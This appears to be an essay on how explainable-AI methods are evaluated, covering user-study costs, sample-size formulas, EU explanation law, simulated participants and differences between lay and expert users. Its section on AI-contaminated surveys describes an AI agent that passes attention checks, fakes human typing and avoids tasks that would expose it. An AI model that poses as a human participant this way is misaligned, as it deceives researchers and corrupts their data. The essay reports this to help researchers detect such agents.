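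A dishonest explanation can pass both a test of faithfulness and a test of understanding. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that tells a refused applicant she would have succeeded with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. Its statement is true and easy to follow, so it could pass both tests.

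### Immature methods and research on model internals

Miller and colleagues do not ask for an experiment with people in every paper. They accept proxy studies as a valid way to evaluate explanations, especially early in a method's development, and consider the computational problems interesting in their own right. Recruiting participants would be wasteful for a method that often produces nothing usable. The method used to generate counterfactuals in the study by Liedeker and colleagues found a valid one for only 755 of 1,625 mushrooms. In the other cases the model's prediction stayed the same, which a computer can check without participants.

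A method can remain in early development indefinitely while its developers describe it as helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues question whether XAI will mature as deep learning did, with practical methods first and firm foundations later, because deep learning researchers could see their progress in the accuracy of predictions and XAI has no comparably clear signal. They propose testing whether a metric predicts how well people perform a specific task with the explanations. If it does, researchers can use the metric for that task at much lower cost, though still as a complement to studies with people.

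Some research makes no claim about users. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often aim only to learn how neural networks work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly exempt such work from their criticism. A biologist who describes how a cell divides does not have to show that patients find the description helpful. Likewise, a researcher who works out how a network adds two numbers should not need a user study, as long as other researchers can check the result.

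If a paper claims that its findings help someone do a job, that claim has to be tested on people. For example, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) tested whether information about a model's internal features helps an auditor tell if the model was trained on toxic comments. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points with five features and not at all with one. However, a language model acted as the auditor, so the result is not yet evidence about human auditors.

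### Calculating the possible benefit first

Guo and colleagues mainly argue that researchers often run user studies too early, before they know whether any explanation could improve the decision in question. They first define a task with a set of possible actions, an unknown fact that determines which action is best, and a score for each outcome. They then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they knew all the statistical patterns in the data and always picked the action with the highest expected score.

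Suppose loan officers score 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake, and 80% of applicants would repay. An ideal decision-maker who knew only this would approve everyone and score 0.80 on average. Suppose also that the same decision-maker would score 0.88 after reading the application files. If they saw only the decisions that officers make without explanations, they would score 0.86. Guo and colleagues define three quantities, of which the first two follow from these figures:

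theoretic value = score with the files − score without them = 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08

human-complementary value = score with the files − score with the officers' decisions = 0.88 − 0.86 = 0.02

behavioural value = officers' actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

The files are worth 8 points, but the officers' own decisions already reflect most of that, so an explanation has little to add. The ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from a feature attribution or a counterfactual, because the software calculates these from the file and the prediction, and they cannot contain further information about whether the applicant will repay. They are valuable because they help real people use information they would otherwise overlook.

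Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the gain did not depend on what the explanations said. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to the participants' own judgements, and changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this result by doing the calculation beforehand. The calculation may also help explain why, in a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions overall.

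This is good advice about which studies to run, but researchers still have to run them, because the human-complementary value requires a sample of people's unaided decisions and the behavioural value requires an experiment. The calculation also depends on the score, which may leave out something important. In the comments on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman's blog post about the paper, a reader imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle, even if that lowered the expected rate of repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the formal task omits part of what matters.

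### Which claims need people?

Whether a paper needs a user study depends on what it claims, and three claims are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What would support it | Does it need people? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Tests against the model, such as removing the features it ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes | No, and users' approval is not evidence for it |
| The explanation is understandable | Intended users correctly predict or describe what the model does | Yes |
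| The explanation is useful for a decision | Intended users make better decisions with it than without it | Yes, although researchers can calculate the possible benefit first |

Faithfulness, ease of understanding and usefulness don't guarantee one another. The fraudulent highlighting that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine is useful without being faithful. The counterfactual "you would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" may be faithful and easy to understand, but the applicant can't act on it.

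Moshkovitz and colleagues note that faithfulness tests that don't involve people measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same method. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would prefer a graded measure, to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. They also hold glass-box models to the same standard, since a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable still needs checking.

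### What European law requires

European law sometimes requires an explanation that a lay person can understand and use. In case C-203/22, the 2025 credit-assessment ruling discussed earlier, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract based on an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand the automated decision and challenge it. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to take the matter to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A faithful explanation that customers cannot follow seems to fall short of this standard, and a company's own engineers are badly placed to judge whether customers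 can follow it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions with serious effects on a person. It is unclear whether people can rely on this right yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU adopted amendments in June that delay the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit. These obligations now start on 2 December 2027, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For now, a refused loan applicant can rely with more certainty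 on the data protection rules that the court interpreted in 2025.

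## What does a user study cost, and what else keeps researchers from running one?

Many researchers accept that claims about users need evidence from users but publish without any, and the usual explanation is cost. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, call studies of real users doing real tasks the ideal way to evaluate explanations, but warn that they take a lot of time and resources. The amount depends largely on who the participants are. Most papers don't include even an online experiment with lay users, which can be fairly cheap.

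### Where the time and money go

A study usually begins with ethics approval. Researchers tell a committee what participants will do, what risks they face, what they will earn and how the team will store their data. A low-risk online experiment may get approval in days or weeks, while a study of patients tends to take longer. The wait costs little money, but it can rule out a study for someone whose method starts working six weeks before a conference deadline.

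Next, the researchers need an interface for participants to use. Explanation software often produces only a list of numbers, which somebody has to turn into a usable screen. Chen, Talwalkar and their collaborators ran a study with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial start-up. The analysts' screen showed the details of a transaction, the model's score, an explanation of the score, and buttons to approve or decline. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers explanations of software agents that learn by trial and error, describes the interfaces in user studies as more or less basic and argues that a good interface matters as much as a good method. If the interface is clumsy, participants may do badly with an explanation they could otherwise have understood.

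Piloting a study, or trying it out on a few people, takes longer than it sounds. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran two pilots just to choose six filler statements for a survey (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). A pilot can also reveal a problem that would have ruined the main study. In a pilot by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, and many of the answers seemed to come from a chatbot (*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*).

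Recruiting lay participants can be the easiest step, because researchers can post the study on an online platform where people sign up. Prolific, one of the largest platforms, charges researchers for the participants' reward, a platform fee and any VAT, according to its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) paid each participant $1 for a survey that took 8.2 minutes on average, or about $7.30 an hour. Domain experts are harder to recruit. Feedzai's analysts had to leave their normal work from time to time to take part, which Chen and Talwalkar say caused many logistical problems.

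Finally, the researchers clean and analyse the data. Cleaning means removing people who answered carelessly or dishonestly, but it can also remove genuine respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of screening respondents, and one of them, which checked people against voter records, made the results less accurate for this reason. Analysis takes longer for some questions than others. A computer can score multiple-choice answers immediately, but written answers usually need two people to read and categorise them.

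### How many participants?

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. They usually express it as a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Suppose participants answer 20 questions about a model and their scores have a standard deviation of 4. If an explanation raises the average by 1.2 correct answers, d is 1.2/4, or 0.3.

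For two groups of equal size, the conventional 5% significance threshold and 80% power:

participants per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. A study needs 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5, 175 to detect 0.3, and 393 to detect 0.2. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

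This makes good comparisons expensive. In the earlier example of a placebo explanation, loan officers found 10 percentage points more mistakes with a feature attribution than with no explanation, but only 2 points more than with the placebo. If scores vary equally in each group, detecting the smaller difference takes about 25 times as many officers. Researchers who skip the placebo therefore save money and effort. Testing whether an effect differs between people with high and low numeracy takes even more participants.

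### One budget, two groups of people

Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 0.3, so they need 350 people for a 20-minute session. The budget below assumes that:

- crowdsourced participants earn $12 an hour, the platform adds a third, and one participant in ten has to be replaced;
- doctors earn $150 an hour, and each takes half an hour of staff time to contact and schedule;
- staff time costs $50 an hour.

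These rates and the staff hours are plausible round numbers, and readers can substitute their own.

| Item | 350 lay participants online | 350 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics application (20 hours) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Interface and piloting (160 hours) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Recruitment (5 or 175 hours) | $250 | $8,750 |
| Payments to participants | $1,556 | $17,500 |
| Platform fee | $519 | None |
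| Cleaning and analysis (80 hours) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $15,325 | $39,250 |

In the lay study, payments and fees come to about $2,100, or 14% of the total cost. Most of the rest is for 265 hours of work, nearly seven weeks for one person. A doctoral student may never be billed for that time, but could have spent it on another method and another paper.

Paying doctors to take part costs 11 times as much, which makes the whole study about two and a half times as expensive. Finding 350 of them is the larger problem. If one in 20 agreed to take part, the researchers would have to invite 7,000. A field study can cost even more, because researchers have to install and maintain a working system, as McAreavey and colleagues did in people's homes.

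### Why expert studies use few people and many cases

Researchers can reduce the number of doctors by having each one judge cases both with and without the explanation. Some doctors are better at diagnosis than others, and in a two-group study those differences add noise. If every doctor works under both conditions, researchers can compare each doctor with themselves, and much of the noise cancels out. The formula becomes:

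participants in total ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r) / d²

Here r is the correlation between the doctors' scores under the two conditions. If r is 0.8 and d is still 0.3, the study needs about 35 doctors in total. At 40 minutes each, they would earn $3,500 altogether, and the whole study would cost about $17,400, not much more than the online study of lay users.

Each participant has to judge many cases because r is high only if the scores are reliable. A doctor's score on three scans is mostly luck, but over 40 scans it depends a good deal on skill, so a doctor who does well under one condition will probably do well under the other. The design also resembles the work of radiologists and fraud analysts, who judge one case after another all day, but not the situation of a refused loan applicant, who has only her own case.

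Having each doctor judge many cases both with and without explanations has two weaknesses. First, doctors who have seen the explanations may keep looking for the same features after the explanations disappear, so researchers have half of the doctors start without them. Second, extra cases can't replace extra doctors, because judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. If 20 doctors each judge 40 scans under a single condition, the study has 800 judgements, but if the correlation between judgements by the same doctor is 0.1, the effective sample is 800 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 163. Researchers who analyse the data as 800 separate judgements will be far too confident in their results. With only three doctors, even thousands of scans would reveal little about doctors in general.

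### Does cost explain the shortage?

Cost seems to influence whom researchers recruit. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of XAI user studies recruit non-experts. But access to participants seems to matter more than price. In the counts described earlier, cancer-imaging studies consulted people, mostly highly paid clinicians, far more often than papers at the main machine-learning conferences did, although the medical studies met a looser standard. If payments were the main obstacle, user studies should instead be common wherever lay participants would do and rare wherever researchers need doctors. A team that includes a radiologist can ask a colleague to take part without paying them.

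User studies are also more common in research on explaining reinforcement learning. Of the 238 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 55 (23%) tested their method on users. This may be because reinforcement learning agents often play simple games, which almost anyone can watch and make predictions about.

Cost is a weaker explanation for why human-computer interaction venues publish more user studies than machine-learning venues, because a participant on Prolific costs the same in both fields. The main other possible explanations are differences in training, reviewing norms and the rewards for new methods.

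Machine-learning courses usually teach students to build and optimise models, but seldom how to write an unbiased question or choose a sample size. Suh and colleagues found leading questions and missing participant numbers, mistakes that someone with a background in experimental psychology would be unlikely to make. These mistakes are indirect evidence that training matters, although haste could also explain some of them.

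The evidence that rewards and reviewing discourage user studies is weaker. Most of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed proposed a new method, but that doesn't show what reviewers rejected. Pičulin and colleagues call on the AI community to appreciate good user studies more. They presumably believe that such studies get too little credit now, but this is weak evidence of how reviewers behave. Acceptance rates for similar submissions with and without user studies would be much better evidence. The difference between venues doesn't settle the matter either, because people who like running user studies may choose to work in human-computer interaction.

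Researchers also risk an unwelcome result. In the Feedzai study, none of the three popular methods tested (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's score alone. In a second experiment, participants matched documents as a stand-in for assigning papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular XAI methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. A researcher presenting a new method has little reason to run a study that might produce such results, especially if reviewers will accept a proxy metric. This is an inference from incentives, and published papers don't show how many researchers have avoided a study for this reason.

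Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of large expert studies and field studies, but not for the lack of online studies with lay users. Researchers' training and incentives may explain why those are scarce, but the support for this comes largely from ruling out other explanations and from what researchers say about their own field.

### Algorithms that stand in for people

Researchers have proposed two cheaper substitutes for participants. One is an algorithm that screens explanations before a human study, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* in 2022. In fraud detection it works as follows:

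1. Researchers collect past transactions for which they know whether there was fraud.
2. For each transaction they assemble everything that an analyst would see, including the model's score and the explanation.
3. They train a machine-learning model to predict fraud from this material.
4. They test it on new transactions and record its accuracy.
5. They repeat the process for each type of explanation, and take the most promising ones to a study with people.

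A low score suggests that the explanation contains little that would help anyone with the decision. When researchers tried this at Feedzai, the results agreed with the disappointing study of real analysts. That is encouraging, but it is only one setting, and it is easier to get agreement that no explanation helps than agreement on which one helps most.

Chen and Talwalkar say that these simulations don't imitate how people make decisions and so should not replace user studies. The algorithm doesn't model boredom, skipped explanations or excessive trust, so it couldn't reproduce the document-matching result, in which highlights made people more confident and less accurate. It also can't represent different audiences. The test accuracy would be the same for a fraud analyst and for a customer whose card the bank had blocked, even if the customer didn't understand any of the labels on the screen.

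### Language models playing participants

The other substitute is a language model that answers as if it were a person. Researchers describe a person to the model, show it the study materials and record its answers. If this worked, a study with 350 simulated participants would cost very little and take minutes.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested an elaborate version of the idea by building "digital twins" of people in a US panel. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and preferences, then compared the people with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were 25% of the scale away from those of the real people, compared with 37% for random answers. Twins built from demographic details alone did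 about as well as the full twins. Across people, the correlation between human and twin answers averaged only about 0.2.

The twins weren't good at predicting group averages either, which may matter more to researchers than individual answers. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, roughly the error expected from asking ten real people. That error could be larger than an effect of 0.3, although any part of it that was the same in both groups would cancel out.

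The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. This could mislead anyone who used the twins to plan a study. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 1.2 correct answers and the true standard deviation is 4, so d is 0.3 and each group needs 175 people. If simulated participants showed the same difference with a standard deviation of 2.4, d would appear to be 0.5 and the formula would give only 63 people per group. A real study of that size would have about a 39% chance of detecting the effect.

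Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4.1, but comparisons from 2026 still find large errors. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau et al., 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated US public opinion poorly, especially for groups such as Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Such errors would be serious in research on whether audiences differ in how they respond to the same explanation.

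Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The same increase in a real random sample cuts the sampling error by about two-thirds. Their system came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

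An independent team, Jahn, Klinke and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion after running a survey about plant-based meat alternatives with three samples from Prolific and 21 synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing human ones. A researcher who repeated a simulated study and got the same answer could easily mistake that for confirmation.

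These studies mostly concern opinions, and models do best on questions that pollsters have already asked many times. A new explanation, such as a chart that a researcher has just designed, is a harder test in one respect, because no one has answered questions about it before.

### Can a model imitate someone with low numeracy?

A model playing a role can give wrong answers to questions it is able to answer correctly. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person, and asked it to name US state capitals. It got 95.5% right when playing people with postgraduate degrees and 30% when playing people who had not finished high school. Westwood aimed only for answers that would look plausible to a researcher, and did not match them to the answers of real people with the same education.

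A model can also produce a plausible score much more easily than it can reproduce the mistakes people make. Someone with low numeracy might read "your income lowered your score by 25 points" as 25%, or think that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than 1 in 10 because 100 is the larger number. To replace that person in a study, a model would have to make those mistakes about as often as people do, and on the same charts. A designer needs to know which mistakes a new explanation will cause, and if the model had to learn this from human data, someone would still have to run the study.

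The closest evidence is discouraging, because the twins that Peng and colleagues built were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, even though each twin had the answers its human counterpart gave to 85 questions on cognitive abilities. Education is only a rough guide to numeracy, so this doesn't show that twins can't imitate people with low numeracy. A direct test would give the same feature attribution to people with low numeracy and to their twins, then check whether both chose the same wrong answers. Until twins pass such a test, simulated participants are least trustworthy for the lay users whom researchers find hardest to imagine.

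### When the participants use AI

Language models also threaten studies that recruit real people. Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch careless participants. It typed its answers one key at a time, with typos, and usually declined tasks that would have exposed it, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. It could often infer what an experiment was about, and Westwood warns that such agents can produce data that falsely confirm a researcher's hypothesis. The hypothesis of an XAI study is usually easy to guess, since researchers usually hope the explanation helps.

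Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they have measured different things. Sehgal and colleagues compared ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a team led by a Prolific employee audited 13 survey providers using Prolific's own detection tool. Zhang and colleagues used five tests, including typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read, and tried them first on people they had met in person. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) reviews reports of AI use by crowd workers.

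| Source | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT contributed to an answer, on Prolific | 1% of 712,930 submissions |
| Audit reported by Retraction Watch | Flagged as probably not human | Under 1% at 12 providers, about 16% on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed at least one of five tests | 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk, 2.4% in person |
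| Lin | Reported use in tasks with a lot of text | Nearly a third |

The evidence for the low figures has weaknesses. Prolific funded the audit, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't given them access to its tool. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, although three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services. But Zhang and colleagues worked independently of Prolific's tool, and the 6% rate they found on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. The choice of platform evidently matters a great deal. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

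Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. By the power formula, researchers would then need 122 people per group instead of 99. At the 1% rate found on Prolific, they would need only 101 if the effect shrank in proportion. If 41% of participants showed no effect at all, they would need 282. AI help can also inflate a result, as it did by 2.3 percentage points in another simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, and a larger sample can't correct that kind of error.

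Studies of how well lay users understand explanations are more vulnerable to AI-assisted answers than these averages suggest. They often pay strangers a small sum to answer factual questions about a chart, and a chatbot can answer such questions from a screenshot. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved knowledge or reasoning, and assistance was more common in longer studies. Participants may also be more tempted to ask a chatbot for help when an explanation is hard to follow. If so, a study comparing two explanations would inflate the scores for the worse one most and understate the difference between them. Researchers who recruit doctors through a hospital at least know that their participants are real doctors, though those doctors could also use a chatbot.

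Dishonest humans may still be a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes Litman, a researcher who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for the money. In a study of explanations, their wrong answers could look like those of lay users with low literacy.

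Penalties for using AI are currently weak. Sehgal and colleagues had payment decisions for 60 submissions where they could confirm that the instructions had banned AI, and all 60 were paid. Researchers can add their own defences, but some could exclude the lay users they most need to hear from. Zhang and colleagues discarded several detection tests because more than 16% of the people they tested in person failed them. Hidden text that traps an AI agent could also confuse a blind participant whose screen reader reads it aloud.

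Rilla and colleagues think the most reliable check is a live supervised session, in which participants answer aloud over a video call, but they note that such sessions take far more staff time. Half an hour of supervision for each of the 350 lay participants budgeted above would add 175 hours and $8,750, raising the cost of the study from about $15,300 to about $24,100.

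## Do lay users and experts respond differently to the same explanation?

Testing an explanation on both doctors and the public means paying for a second study, so it matters whether results from one group hold for the other. Comparing separate studies rarely settles this, because they usually differ in tasks, explanations and measures as well as participants. Giving the same explanations to people with different expertise is more informative, but *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) describes rigorous comparisons of novices and experts as scarce.

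### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested several explanation formats, including some written by a language model, on lay people and primary care physicians who were diagnosing skin conditions. The lay participants showed more automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Experienced physicians coped better with incorrect advice.

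Because physicians can check a diagnosis against what they know about skin disease, they would probably resist bad advice better even without an explanation. To learn whether the explanation itself affects the two groups differently, researchers need to know how much each group changes when they add it:

difference in effect = (lay users with − lay users without) − (experts with − experts without)

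Suppose lay people accept 60% of wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 70% with one, while physicians accept 30% and 40%. The physicians make far fewer mistakes, but the explanation increases the share of wrong diagnoses accepted by 10 percentage points in both groups. Several of the comparisons below have no condition without an explanation, so they show how the groups differ but not whether explanations affect them differently.

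Abarca and colleagues compared ten machine-learning experts with ten novices on DashAI, open-source software for building models without writing code. In sessions of about an hour, participants produced and interpreted three kinds of explanation: SHAP scores for a single prediction, a ranking of features by how much the model's performance dropped when their values were shuffled, and a plot of how the prediction changed as one feature varied. At least 16 of the 20 participants completed each task. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts were more likely to find them incomplete or short of detail. However, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). By the formula given earlier, ten people per group give 80% power only for very large differences, of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. The study is therefore weak evidence that the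 groups differ, and equal ratings would also have been weak evidence that they are alike.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured people's experience on a scale of how often they used XAI tools. They showed 128 people on Prolific seven charts from explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, once alone and once with a language model's written explanation of the chart. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. People who seldom used XAI tools gained most, and the gain was about 0.16 points smaller for each step up in frequency.

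This result fits the idea that novices need more help with charts, but it may also reflect the rating scale. Frequent users gave higher ratings overall, so they had less room to move up a scale that ended at five. Truss and colleagues also measured only what participants thought they understood, so some of the text might have raised ratings without teaching them anything about the model. Perceived understanding rose most for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, and the text beside it mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

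Even a paper that tests both groups may not allow a comparison. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) covers explanations that name the intermediate concepts a model recognised. The dermatology specialists diagnosed skin diseases, whereas the 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. Each task suited its participants, but any difference in results could come from the task rather than from expertise.

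### Robots, mushrooms and the same explanation read two ways

For *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) recruited 96 students on a US university's AI course and 83 crowd workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and relying on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched three robots make identical moves. One gave reasons in plain English, one only announced each move ("I will stand still"), and one displayed five unlabelled numbers. Nobody told the participants that the numbers were estimates of the future reward from each possible action. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed.

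Crowd workers and AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons about equally highly. Crowd workers had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and the reverse was true for the robot with the numbers. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet judged the robot that displayed them to be more intelligent. Many assumed that an algorithm must be behind the numbers and that they could use the numbers to debug the robot. But all three robots used the same algorithm, and the numbers could not be used to explain why the robot valued one action over another.

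Some crowd workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. One wrote that they considered the robot intelligent because they could not understand its output. The two groups made a similar mistake for different reasons, so a warning that helped one might not help the other. Telling the students that the numbers were no use for debugging would address their mistake, but not that of the crowd workers, who had never planned to debug anything.

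These are opinions about robots in a game, and the students are still training to be technical experts and differ from paid crowd workers in more than their knowledge of AI. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) included domain experts and interviewed people while they read the explanations. They trained a model to tell edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones and showed the same slides to 39 people in Poland. Thirteen were mushroom experts, including professional mycologists and serious amateurs, and 26 were students of computing, the humanities or the social sciences. The slides included SHAP and LIME charts, counterfactuals, and simple rules from a method called Anchor. Participants thought aloud about what they learned from each slide about identifying edible mushrooms.

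All the experts objected that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. They used the charts mainly to judge the data behind the model, and when a chart contradicted what they knew about mushrooms, they stopped interpreting it. Some talked about mushroom biology instead. Bobek and colleagues think some of them were hiding that they could not read the chart, while others had concluded that it was useless for identification.

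Most students had nothing to compare the charts with, so they concentrated on working out what they meant. A few said they knew a lot about mushrooms but would defer to the AI, perhaps partly because teachers were conducting the interviews. Students without technical training found the explanations rather incomprehensible, while computing students and mushroom experts found them rather understandable. Yet most people in every group considered them the hardest data visualisations they had ever seen, and Bobek and colleagues concluded that no group fully understood how the model worked.

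A study with students alone could easily have missed the experts' objection. The model was 99.97% accurate on its dataset, and an explanation could describe it faithfully but leave out the fact that matters most to someone picking mushrooms. If only experts had taken part, the study would have missed the risk that people without their knowledge may use the chart to decide what is safe to eat.

Research by Han and colleagues suggests a similar difference in trust. As *Transparent AI* (2025) summarises it, lay people's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was to the model, while domain experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. Such an expert will reject a faithful explanation of a bad model, which is useful, but may also reject one that reveals something new and true. The result for lay people is more surprising, because Jacovi and Goldberg argue that participants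 cannot judge faithfulness. That result probably depends on how much of the model's behaviour participants can see, since someone who has watched a model make many predictions can check an explanation against them.

The format of an explanation can also affect lay users and experts differently. In 2021 Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert compared visual and textual explanations among people with different levels of expertise. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the textual ones. Combining the two improved their understanding without making the explanations harder to use.

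### Experts misuse explanations too

Experts may also trust explanations too much, as the AI students did when they put faith in meaningless numbers. Ehsan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists used interpretability tools, as evidence that explanations can create over-trust and a false sense of security. Technical training helps people read a SHAP chart, but it may also make them quicker to assume that the chart means the model is sound.

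Clinicians can be misled as well. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about several ways of explaining AI diagnoses from medical images. The physicians rated a written report combined with a box drawn around the suspicious area best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. This is consistent with the finding that physicians resist bad advice better than lay people do, since lay people may be misled even more often. The survey doesn't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust, which would require a comparison with the same false diagnoses presented without explanations.

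Experience within a profession also affects how people respond to explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, in their performance and their own opinion, while experienced clinicians did not benefit significantly. One likely reason is that specialists already know most of what the explanation points out. But specialists can benefit from the right format. In a study by Prinster and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, radiologists became more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual scan than with explanations based on typical examples of each class.

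Experts' reports of their own behaviour can be unreliable. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports the reverse for a prototype scheduling tool. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but neither their confidence nor how often they accepted the AI's recommendations changed significantly. Their trust correlated strongly with how explainable they found the system (r = 0.71). The paper compares this to the effect of a placebo explanation.

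Amarasinghe and colleagues found that fraud analysts at Feedzai did not make better decisions with LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. Their experiment was designed to remove simplifying assumptions from an earlier study of the same task, and it led them to different conclusions. Recruiting real experts therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic result, because researchers who give analysts an artificial version of their job may learn only how they handle that version.

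### Is "expert" a single category?

Much of the literature groups users too broadly to account for this evidence. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that papers tended to portray users as either lay users or developers, and that few addressed different levels of AI literacy. A mycologist using software that makes predictions about fungi fits neither group, because she is an expert on fungi but may be a novice about the software.

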